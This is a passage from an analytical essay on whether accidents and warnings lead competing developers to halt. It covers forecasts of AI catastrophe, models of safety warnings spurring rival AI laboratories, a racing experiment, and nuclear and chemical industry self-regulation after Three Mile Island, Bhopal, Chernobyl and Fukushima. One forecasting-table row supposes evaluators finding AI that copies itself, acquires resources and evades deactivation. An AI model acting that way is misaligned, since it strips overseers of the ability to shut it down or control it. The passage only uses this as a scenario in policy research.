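| Event by 2030 | Time spent on the forecast | Sceptics, without and with the event | Concerned group, without and with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
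| A "warning shot" | 10 minutes | 0.10%, 0.25% | 22%, 32% |
| "Escalating warning shots": two events with large and increasing numbers of deaths | 10 minutes | 0.10%, 0.32% | 23%, 37% |
| "Escalating warning shots" again | About an hour | 0.10%, 1.30% | 23%, 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | About an hour | 0.10%, 1.00% | 23%, 25% |

In their answers about a single warning shot, the sceptics raised their odds of catastrophe 2.5 times and the concerned group raised theirs only 1.7 times. The sceptics still ended up at a low figure because they had started at one. An accident can be equally persuasive to two developers and still widen the gap between their estimates. If it multiplies both developers' odds by ten, one who starts at 20% rises to 71%, and one who starts at 0.1% rises to only 1%. To reach 5%, the level at which the cautious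 firms halted in the four-firm example, the more sceptical developer would need evidence that multiplied its odds by more than 50.

When given an hour to think about escalating deaths, the sceptics raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe thirteenfold, while the concerned group lowered theirs from 23% to 17%. Participants were forecasting how the century would turn out, including how people would react, and deaths on that scale might provoke strong countermeasures. The lower estimate therefore doesn't mean that the deaths would reassure anyone about the technology. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their overall estimates during the project, three gave as a reason that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. A forecast of catastrophe is a poor measure of willingness to stop, because someone may come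 to think AI is more dangerous and still become more optimistic if they expect others to respond.

The sceptics' answers also show that evidence other than a disaster could change their minds. A finding that AI could copy itself and evade deactivation, which need not involve any deaths, would have raised their estimate to 1%, four times the figure for a single warning shot. Their estimate would have risen just as far if superforecasters as a group had come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group would learn most from a change of mind among people who already shared its views. If developers are similar, an accident that frightens a sceptical company's own senior researchers may do more to slow it than one that frightens its critics.

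These forecasts were made three years before the accidents of 2026, and people may be bad at predicting how they would react to something so far off. The medians are also rough, because each group had only 11 people. And people who give low probabilities can still be very worried. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another comment from the sceptics' side was that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity deserves the same policy response as a 25% chance. A developer with that attitude might halt at 1%, and so need far less evidence than the 5% threshold implies.

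### Warnings as news of a rival's progress

A developer can also fully believe a warning and respond by speeding up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found solid evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. If the laboratory publishes the evidence, outsiders can protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced systems, so a rival that reads the warning can infer that the laboratory is probably ahead. The rival then either keeps its planned pace or speeds up its research.

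Speeding up is worth more to the rival if the laboratory is ahead and the rival can still catch up. It also has a cost, and a confirmed hazard adds to that cost because the rival would suffer from an accident too. The rival is willing to speed up after a warning when:

chance that the laboratory is ahead ≥ (cost of speeding up + added risk − gain if the laboratory is not ahead) / (gain if it is ahead − gain if it is not)

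In Ding's numerical example, speeding up gains the rival 10 if the laboratory is ahead and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also takes 3 from the rival's payoff, and the added risk from the hazard takes another 3, so the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is ahead. Among laboratories that find a hazard, 70% are ahead, so if they all had to publish their findings, the rival would speed up every time. If the added risk were more than 4, the threshold would exceed 70% and the rival would not speed up.

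Ding assumes that publishing a warning is voluntary. Laboratories that are ahead have the most to lose by publishing. In the example, an advanced laboratory loses 3 if a rival speeds up, while any other laboratory loses 1. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often than others with the same evidence of danger. The rival knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is ahead. If the rival sped up after every warning, so few advanced laboratories might publish that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. If it never sped up, advanced laboratories would publish as often as the others, and speeding up would be worthwhile again. There is a point between these extremes where the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others.

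In the example, each warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident by three percentage points, while a rival that speeds up increases it by four. Warnings therefore lower the total risk if the rival speeds up after fewer than three quarters of them. Ding proved that voluntary warnings always lower the risk if a laboratory's only reason for publishing them is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. Publishing has drawbacks for the laboratory and may provoke the rival, so the laboratory publishes only when the protection outweighs the extra danger.

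That reasoning fails once the laboratory also gets something else out of publishing, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Ding's formulas give these results for different sizes of outside reward, measured in the same units as the costs above:

| Outside reward for a warning | Advanced laboratories that publish a hazard | Other laboratories that publish a hazard | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
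|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward leads laboratories to share warnings they would otherwise withhold. A large reward does too, but the rival then speeds up so often that everyone would be safer if the laboratories said nothing. The changes are small partly because only a fifth of evaluations find a hazard.

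Ding begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of trusted access to AI for cybersecurity. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. If Altman was right about the motive, publicity was part of Anthropic's reward, and the proof that voluntary warnings reduce risk would not apply.

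One remedy is to let laboratories report hazards to defenders in confidence. In the example with a reward of 3.25, adding this option reduces the share of public warnings that provoke the rival from 61% to 8%. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the option, even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders. But a rival that never hears of a hazard can't be alarmed by it, so confidential reporting prevents some racing without creating shared alarm.

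In the model, a warning cannot slow both laboratories down, because the rival can only keep to its plan or speed up. The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up, and Ding notes that the same news would discourage a rival with no hope of doing so. Unlike a warning, an accident may be impossible for the developer to keep quiet, but it can also reveal both a danger and how capable the developer's AI is, as the July break-in did with OpenAI's agents.

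### Copying a rival that carries on

The rival in Ding's model calculates its best response, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people respond. They paired volunteers online, and each volunteer played a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

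A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, someone in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45% risk. Each player's Unsafe choices put only that player at risk of a setback.

Over nine rounds, the average game length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Even so, participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk.

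Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after the first results departed from their model. Players in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than those in the other two, so the level of danger did have some influence.

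The study's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns the researchers did not set out to test. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The effect was smaller in the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, where it just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the figures don't prove that one Unsafe move causes the next.

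The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads people to take risks, is weaker. In the most detailed version of the analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in a version that left out how the player had begun the game. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again. Players' responses to the opponent's last move are therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than their responses to their position in the race.

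If AI developers tend to copy their rivals, then when one company carries on after an accident, others may do the same even though they are frightened. But if people respond to a rival's caution as well as to its recklessness, a company that visibly halts may persuade others to halt too.

To see where such copying might lead, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When selection was strong, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. (The simulation fitted the real players better when selection was weak and behaviour was noisy.) Selection can thus favour caution when recklessness is dangerous enough to the reckless player. It would be less likely to do so in an AI race, because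 a catastrophe would also harm the developers that had stopped.

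## Industries that policed themselves: US nuclear power after 1979, chemicals after Bhopal

Careful firms have a reason to restrain a careless rival when its accident would harm them too. For this reason, American nuclear power companies set up a body to inspect one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and American chemical companies adopted a common code of conduct after a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Neither industry stopped operating. Both hoped to continue by making their most careless members safer, but only the nuclear companies gave one another much power to restrain them.

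### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, two of the themes in the commission's recommendations were the involvement of senior managers and learning from experience.

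The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite a finding that the shares of electric utilities as a group lost value. They also quote the founding chairman of the industry's new safety body, who realised that an event at any American plant could affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the utilities responded and judges the result a surprising success for self-regulation.

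The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 and paid for it themselves. INPO sets standards for running a plant and sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to check whether each plant meets them. The teams watch operators and maintenance crews at work, then report to the company's top executives in a private meeting. In the 1980s INPO graded plants from 1 (the best) to 5 and showed the grades to the chief executives of all the member companies in a closed meeting. A chief executive with a badly run plant therefore had to face the people whose businesses that plant endangered.

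The grades mattered to insurers too. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, insured Philadelphia Electric on the condition that INPO send the insurer its report on each of the company's reactors. INPO could not close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could.

Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and portrays safety practices before the accident as appalling. It is hard to tell how much of the later improvement was due to INPO, because all the nuclear utilities joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years.

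### Peach Bottom: could peers stop a member?

Philadelphia Electric ran a plant with two reactors at Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the company's board a letter setting out everything INPO had done about the plant since 1984. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The letter is an unusually detailed record of what other operators could and couldn't do about a bad one.

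In December 1984 INPO found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5. The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, counts 431 shortcomings in that inspection, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to warn the two top executives in person, after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO inspected again in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

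The government was also pressing the company. In June 1986 the NRC fined it $200,000 for a run of operator errors, and in November the agency's chairman met privately with the chief executive.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the plant's one running reactor; the other was already down for refuelling. The legal ground, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), was that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

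The tip came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first complained to management, without success. When the company interviewed staff afterwards, they described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, the sleeping had gone on for at least five months. It had therefore begun by about the time INPO raised the plant's grade.

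INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric for more than two years, but the plant kept running until the government closed it. INPO's inspectors could see that standards were low, but people on the night shift discovered the worst problems. The inspectors visited about once a year, and the operators knew when they were there.

INPO had more influence on the restart. In August 1987 the company submitted a recovery plan that mostly blamed the operators. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that improvements at the plant would not last unless headquarters changed its approach. In September INPO rated the closed plant 5 again. In a letter the following January, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have lost a job over it. He asked the company to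 send copies to the NRC, the insurer and the utilities that co-owned the plant.

Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the company believed the letter raised "no new substantive issues", although he accepted responsibility for the failures. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). One reactor restarted in May 1989 and the other in December 1989 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

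The letter probably had so much influence because the plant was already shut and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. A similar warning from Pate in January 1986, when the plant was earning money, had drawn a defensive reply.

### How cheap was caution for a monopoly?

When Peach Bottom closed, Philadelphia Electric didn't lose its customers to rivals. In the 1980s an American utility usually had a monopoly in its region, and a state commission set its prices. Households in Philadelphia couldn't switch to a company whose reactors were still running, so Philadelphia Electric bought power elsewhere and kept supplying them. In terms of the Price equation, the shutdown cost the company money but hardly any market share, so there was almost no selection against stopping.

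The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of a record $1.25 million fine. This was roughly $10 million for each month between the shutdown order and the first restart. State price regulators could soften such costs by letting a utility recover reasonable spending from its customers, but they could also refuse to make customers pay for mismanagement. A utility could therefore expect to recover the cost of better training more easily than the cost of a scandal.

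Monopoly also made it easier for utilities to help each other. A utility could send its best people to inspect a plant in another state without helping a competitor, whereas an AI company that invited a rival's engineers into its laboratory would expose its trade secrets to them.

Yet Philadelphia Electric's managers ignored two years of warnings even though no rival stood to gain from a shutdown. Pate blamed a culture, set from the top, in which people played down problems or failed to report them.

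### Bhopal and a shared reputation

Chemical companies had no regional monopolies. On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal in the deadliest industrial accident on record. The leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more.

The Bhopal accident soon affected other chemical companies. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that Dow could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything to do with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

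Barnett and King explain this by comparing an industry's reputation to a fishing ground, which any one user can spoil for the rest. Outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so they judge, boycott or regulate the whole industry. When the US government couldn't work out who had filled toxic waste dumps, for example, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

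To measure how far one firm's accident harmed others, Barnett and King collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Each had killed or injured someone, and they left out Bhopal itself as too extreme. They then looked at the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the next five days, after allowing for how those shares would normally have moved. The sample covered 735 companies. For firms with a plant in the same line of business as the one that had the accident, the average loss was:

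| Period | Loss in share value after another firm's accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| From Bhopal until the industry's new code of conduct | About 1.1% |
| After the code, from 1990 | Negligible |

A company that had an accident lost about 1% on average over the two decades, so in the late 1980s a rival's accident cost a chemical company roughly as much as one of its own. This is the opposite of the competitive penalty for stopping. A careful company lost money when a rival had an accident, rather than winning the rival's customers, and so had a financial interest in the rival's caution.

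The losses were small, and Barnett and King doubt that these losses alone drove the industry to organise. They think fear of another very large accident also mattered. Their model explains only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices, which is to be expected because so much other news affects prices. They also checked whether investors had simply forgotten about Bhopal by the 1990s, but time since the disaster did not explain the change.

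### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The industry responded with Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted in October 1989. The association was the main trade body for US chemical firms. Its members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to pollution.

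King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive.

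The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for this by the time King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rivals may punish one another.

One of the programme's promises was that companies would tell the public about their safety policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a public interest group tested this in 1992 by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions, and only 58% responded. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its calls two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to supply the information.

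### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register in which American factories report their emissions. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and scored every facility by how much more or less it emitted than others of its size in the same line of business.

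Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong, since they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had the most to learn or because they wanted the respectability that membership gave them.

Members' scores then improved by 0.045 less each year than non-members' scores, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. This difference was statistically significant. A stricter test that removed permanent differences between firms also gave a negative estimate (−0.070), but it was not significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme brought no improvement than that it did harm.

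Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but membership doesn't account for the decline. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that did not join.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, thought this comparison inconclusive because firms chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined in order to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. They looked for plants whose membership had little to do with their own emissions. Suppose political pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, and any change in its emissions is more likely to reflect the programme. (This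 assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the other.)

A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, which is more than a typical year's reduction. A later study by the same researchers, covering more plants, estimated the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at about 16%.

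Accidents are a better test of a programme that began with Bhopal, and the early results on accidents were more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and, according to Li and colleagues, found that joining the programme led to fewer workplace accidents. A code without penalties may be enough to reduce accidents but not pollution, because a company gains directly from preventing an explosion in its own plant, while most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people.

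Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found that Responsible Care no longer significantly reduced its members' accidents. They suggest either that the programme helped only its early members in its early years, or that other companies had caught up.

### Outside auditors arrive

The association eventually accepted part of the criticism and made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005. This made it possible to test whether the lack of inspection had been the programme's only problem.

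*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, between 1996 and 2010. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. The auditors certified management practices, and a company could have all the required procedures without reducing its emissions.

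The requirement remains in force. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* credits the programme with making members three times safer than chemical companies outside the association. This comparison can't separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of company that joins.

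These results make the share-price evidence harder to interpret. After 1989, investors stopped punishing the whole industry for one firm's accident, although members were not cutting pollution any faster than other companies. Barnett and King found that the change came from accidents at member companies, which now did less damage to other firms' share prices. They think the programme reassured people by giving them information. Members had conducted thousands of plant tours, and the association had improved its emergency centre, which put rescue workers in touch with chemical experts. The early fall in accidents may also have helped.

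If reassurance was the main cause, the programme weakened the pressure that had created it. Once a rival's accident no longer lowered a company's share price, the company had less reason to care how the rival ran its plants. King and Lenox warn more generally that a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by influencing public opinion, whereas a fishermen's union has to protect the fish themselves.

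### What gave the nuclear industry more control

The two industries differed in several ways at once:

| | US nuclear power | US chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outside the scheme | None that ran a nuclear plant | About nine in ten, though members made most of the output |
| Inspection | Regular visits by INPO teams | Self-assessment, with outside auditors from 2005 |
| Pressure on a bad member | Grades known to other chief executives and the insurer; appeals to the board | Advice from the association; no expulsions in the first decade |
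| Government | Could close a plant, and did | Regulated the industry but did not enforce the code |
| Could rivals take its customers? | Hardly | Yes |

Two cases are too few to show exactly how much each difference mattered, but some of the evidence within each industry helps. Philadelphia Electric wasn't cautious even though it had a monopoly, and outside inspection alone didn't measurably improve Responsible Care. In an article for the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists both impartial checks and an outside threat, from campaigners or government, as features of successful schemes. The later studies of certification suggest that checks do little without such a threat.

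Expulsion would have been a weak threat in the chemical industry even if the association had used it. Nash observes that firms can get many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining. An expelled company could also keep making and selling chemicals. By contrast, a utility that clashed with INPO risked trouble with its insurer and its regulator, and it couldn't run a reactor without a licence.

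King and Lenox also thought the regulator was decisive. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and write that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the agency, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They don't name the plant. At Peach Bottom, the NRC ordered a shutdown after a tip from contractors, ten months before INPO's full criticism reached the agency. INPO was therefore less willing to call on the regulator than the phrase implies, at least while it still hoped to persuade a member in private.

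The regulator's threat also depended on politics. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that enforcement grew stricter after 1979 and that a Republican Congress then attacked it in the 1990s.

Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, but they compete for customers, like the chemical companies. Inspecting one another might show them which developer is the most careless. They would still need someone with the legal power to stop that developer, judging by what happened at Peach Bottom.

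## Chernobyl and Fukushima: how different countries reacted

No regulator can close reactors in every country, so each government decided for itself whether to stop after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The whole world had followed the same events, but governments reacted very differently. After Fukushima, Germany gave up nuclear power, while Japan let all its reactors stop and later restarted some of them. China suspended approvals of new reactors for 19 months but kept building the ones it had begun. It now has about half of the reactors under construction worldwide.

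### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed one of the four reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and a fire released radioactive material for about nine days. Soviet officials waited 36 hours before telling nearby residents. Air monitors in Sweden then picked up the radiation, and Moscow acknowledged the accident on 28 April. Most of the fallout landed in Belarus, but rain also brought some down in Norway, the Alps and the Scottish Highlands.

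Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Under the first, a country must immediately warn others of an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. It must also report details including the time, place, likely cause and expected spread of the release, according to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Under the second, countries tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend in an emergency, but each decides for itself whether to lend them, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

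Neither treaty obliges anyone to shut a reactor, even at the site of an accident. The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's three surviving reactors, and the last of them ran until December 2000. A duty to warn requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident of its own, and any country can leave the notification treaty with a year's notice. The treaty makes it more likely that every government will hear of the next accident at about the same time, which is one part of shared alarm, but it leaves each government to decide how to respond.

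The companies that run reactors also organised. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow and modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Like INPO's founders, they had realised that an accident at one plant affected every plant, according to WANO's *35 years of nuclear excellence*. Experts from member companies have reviewed one another's plants since 1992, starting with Paks in Hungary. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* reports that WANO now links all 115 nuclear plant operators, in 34 countries.

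Unlike INPO, WANO has no single regulator over all its members. If a member ignores its advice, only that member or its government can shut the plant.

### Reactor building in democracies and elsewhere

Even without a treaty, Chernobyl may still have led countries to stop building reactors. In a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) examined up to 64 years of data for each of 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. They compared the average yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl. They did this separately for the 15 countries that scored at least 8 out of 10 on a standard scale of democracy in 1985, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan. The other 19 included China, South Korea and the countries of the former Soviet bloc.

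The estimates below give the change in yearly growth after Chernobyl, in reactors per country:

| What the estimate allows for | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent differences between countries | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Those differences and income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Those differences and each country's own long-run trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

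In the last two rows, the average democracy gained about one fewer reactor a year than its earlier pattern would predict, and the average country in the other group gained about 0.3 fewer. Part of the gap exists because the democracies had more growth to lose. In 1985 they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors and were adding reactors faster than the other group.

Makarin and colleagues think politics explains much of the rest. In a democracy, opponents can often delay a plant after the government has approved it. In an earlier summary of the project, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays and finds that it was greater in those with large fossil fuel reserves.

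Coal, oil and gas companies compete with nuclear power, and the Chernobyl accident may have given them a chance to weaken it. Makarin and colleagues matched the fossil fuel industry's donations to members of the US Congress with more than 37,000 individual votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who had received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not to raise other questions of public safety. The American result could also have arisen because companies gave more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

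A more basic weakness of the method is that every country in the study knew about Chernobyl, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The estimated effect of the accident therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s. Reactors also take years to build, so those that started up in 1987 had been ordered long before. A sudden drop in that year could come from delays or closures, but not from a new reluctance to order reactors.

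The slowdown in reactor orders began before Chernobyl. American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. The number under construction worldwide had peaked at 234 in 1979, according to the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report, cited by the anti-nuclear campaigner Green (2026) in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor. The study is therefore better evidence that democracies and other countries diverged after 1986 than that Chernobyl caused all of the slowdown.

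Democracies also reacted differently from one another. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. In Finland, the share of people who viewed nuclear power positively fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl, according to figures cited by Makarin and colleagues. But Finland later became one of the few countries in western Europe to build a new reactor. Distance from the accident doesn't explain the differences either. The Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia and its neighbours, observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory. Ukraine itself came to rely on nuclear power for more than half of its electricity.

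### Germany, Japan and China after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Regulators gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's.

The table below shows how much three countries have since diverged on nuclear power. The 2026 figures come from Green, the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and the US Energy Information Administration's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026).

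| | Germany | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors just before the accident | 17 | 54 | 13 |
| Operating reactors in mid-2026 | None | 15, with 18 more in long-term outage | 60 |
| Reactors under construction in 2026 | None | 2 | 36 or 37, about half of the world total |

Germany had already decided to leave nuclear power before Fukushima. A 2002 law planned to close the reactors after an average of 32 years. In 2010 a new government gave them more time, but the accident led Germany to reverse that extension within a year. Eight of the 17 reactors shut immediately, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. On 30 June 2011 parliament voted by a large majority to end the licences of those eight and set closing dates for the other nine, according to the German government's page *Nuclear facilities*.

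Germany kept to its decision after the alarm had faded. When Russia cut its gas supplies in 2022, the government postponed the closure of the last three reactors by only three and a half months, to 15 April 2023. *It is official*, from the Polish research institute OSW, notes that neither the energy crisis nor stricter climate targets changed the policy. German law still allows no licences for new commercial nuclear plants, according to *Nuclear installations in Germany*, from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste.

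Japan's reactors all shut down after the accident, though the country never passed a law to give them up. Each reactor had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and local authorities would not agree to restart them. The last one stopped on 5 May 2012. Two reactors ran again from July 2012 to September 2013. None ran after that until August 2015, when the first to meet new safety standards restarted. The owners have permanently closed 21 of the original 54, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi.

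Japan's whole reactor fleet closed without anyone having to decide to close it, because each reactor stopped when its inspection fell due. Reopening each one did require a decision, which helps to explain why the halt lasted so much longer than the government had intended. The regulator at Peach Bottom had a similar advantage once that plant was shut, because reopening it also required a decision.

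China had more than 25 reactors under construction in March 2011. Five days after the Fukushima accident its cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals for new plants and ordered safety checks. Work continued on most of the plants already under construction. Approvals resumed in October 2012, at first only for coastal sites. At the end of 2025 China had led the world in nuclear capacity under construction for 19 years in a row, according to an industry report that Zheng (2026) describes, so it held the lead before the accident and throughout the suspension. By April 2026 it had approved 16 more reactors beyond those it was building, according to CGTN's *125 GW* (2026).

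A 19-month gap in approvals is short compared with the time it takes to build a reactor, which averaged nearly 11 years for those that came online between 2023 and 2025. An AI developer that trained nothing new for 19 months would fall several models behind.

At the same level of alarm after Fukushima, Germany closed reactors and China only checked its own. Germany had a powerful anti-nuclear movement and a plan to exit nuclear power that it had only just weakened, so moderate alarm was enough to make it close reactors. China was expanding its electricity supply and had planned much of the growth around nuclear power. Japan is harder to fit into this pattern, since its government had strongly favoured nuclear power, but the accident happened there.

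Public fear did not reliably predict national policy. American support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, according to polls cited by Makarin and colleagues. Yet the United States kept most of its reactors running and adopted no plan to phase them out.

### Why Fukushima led to no new treaty

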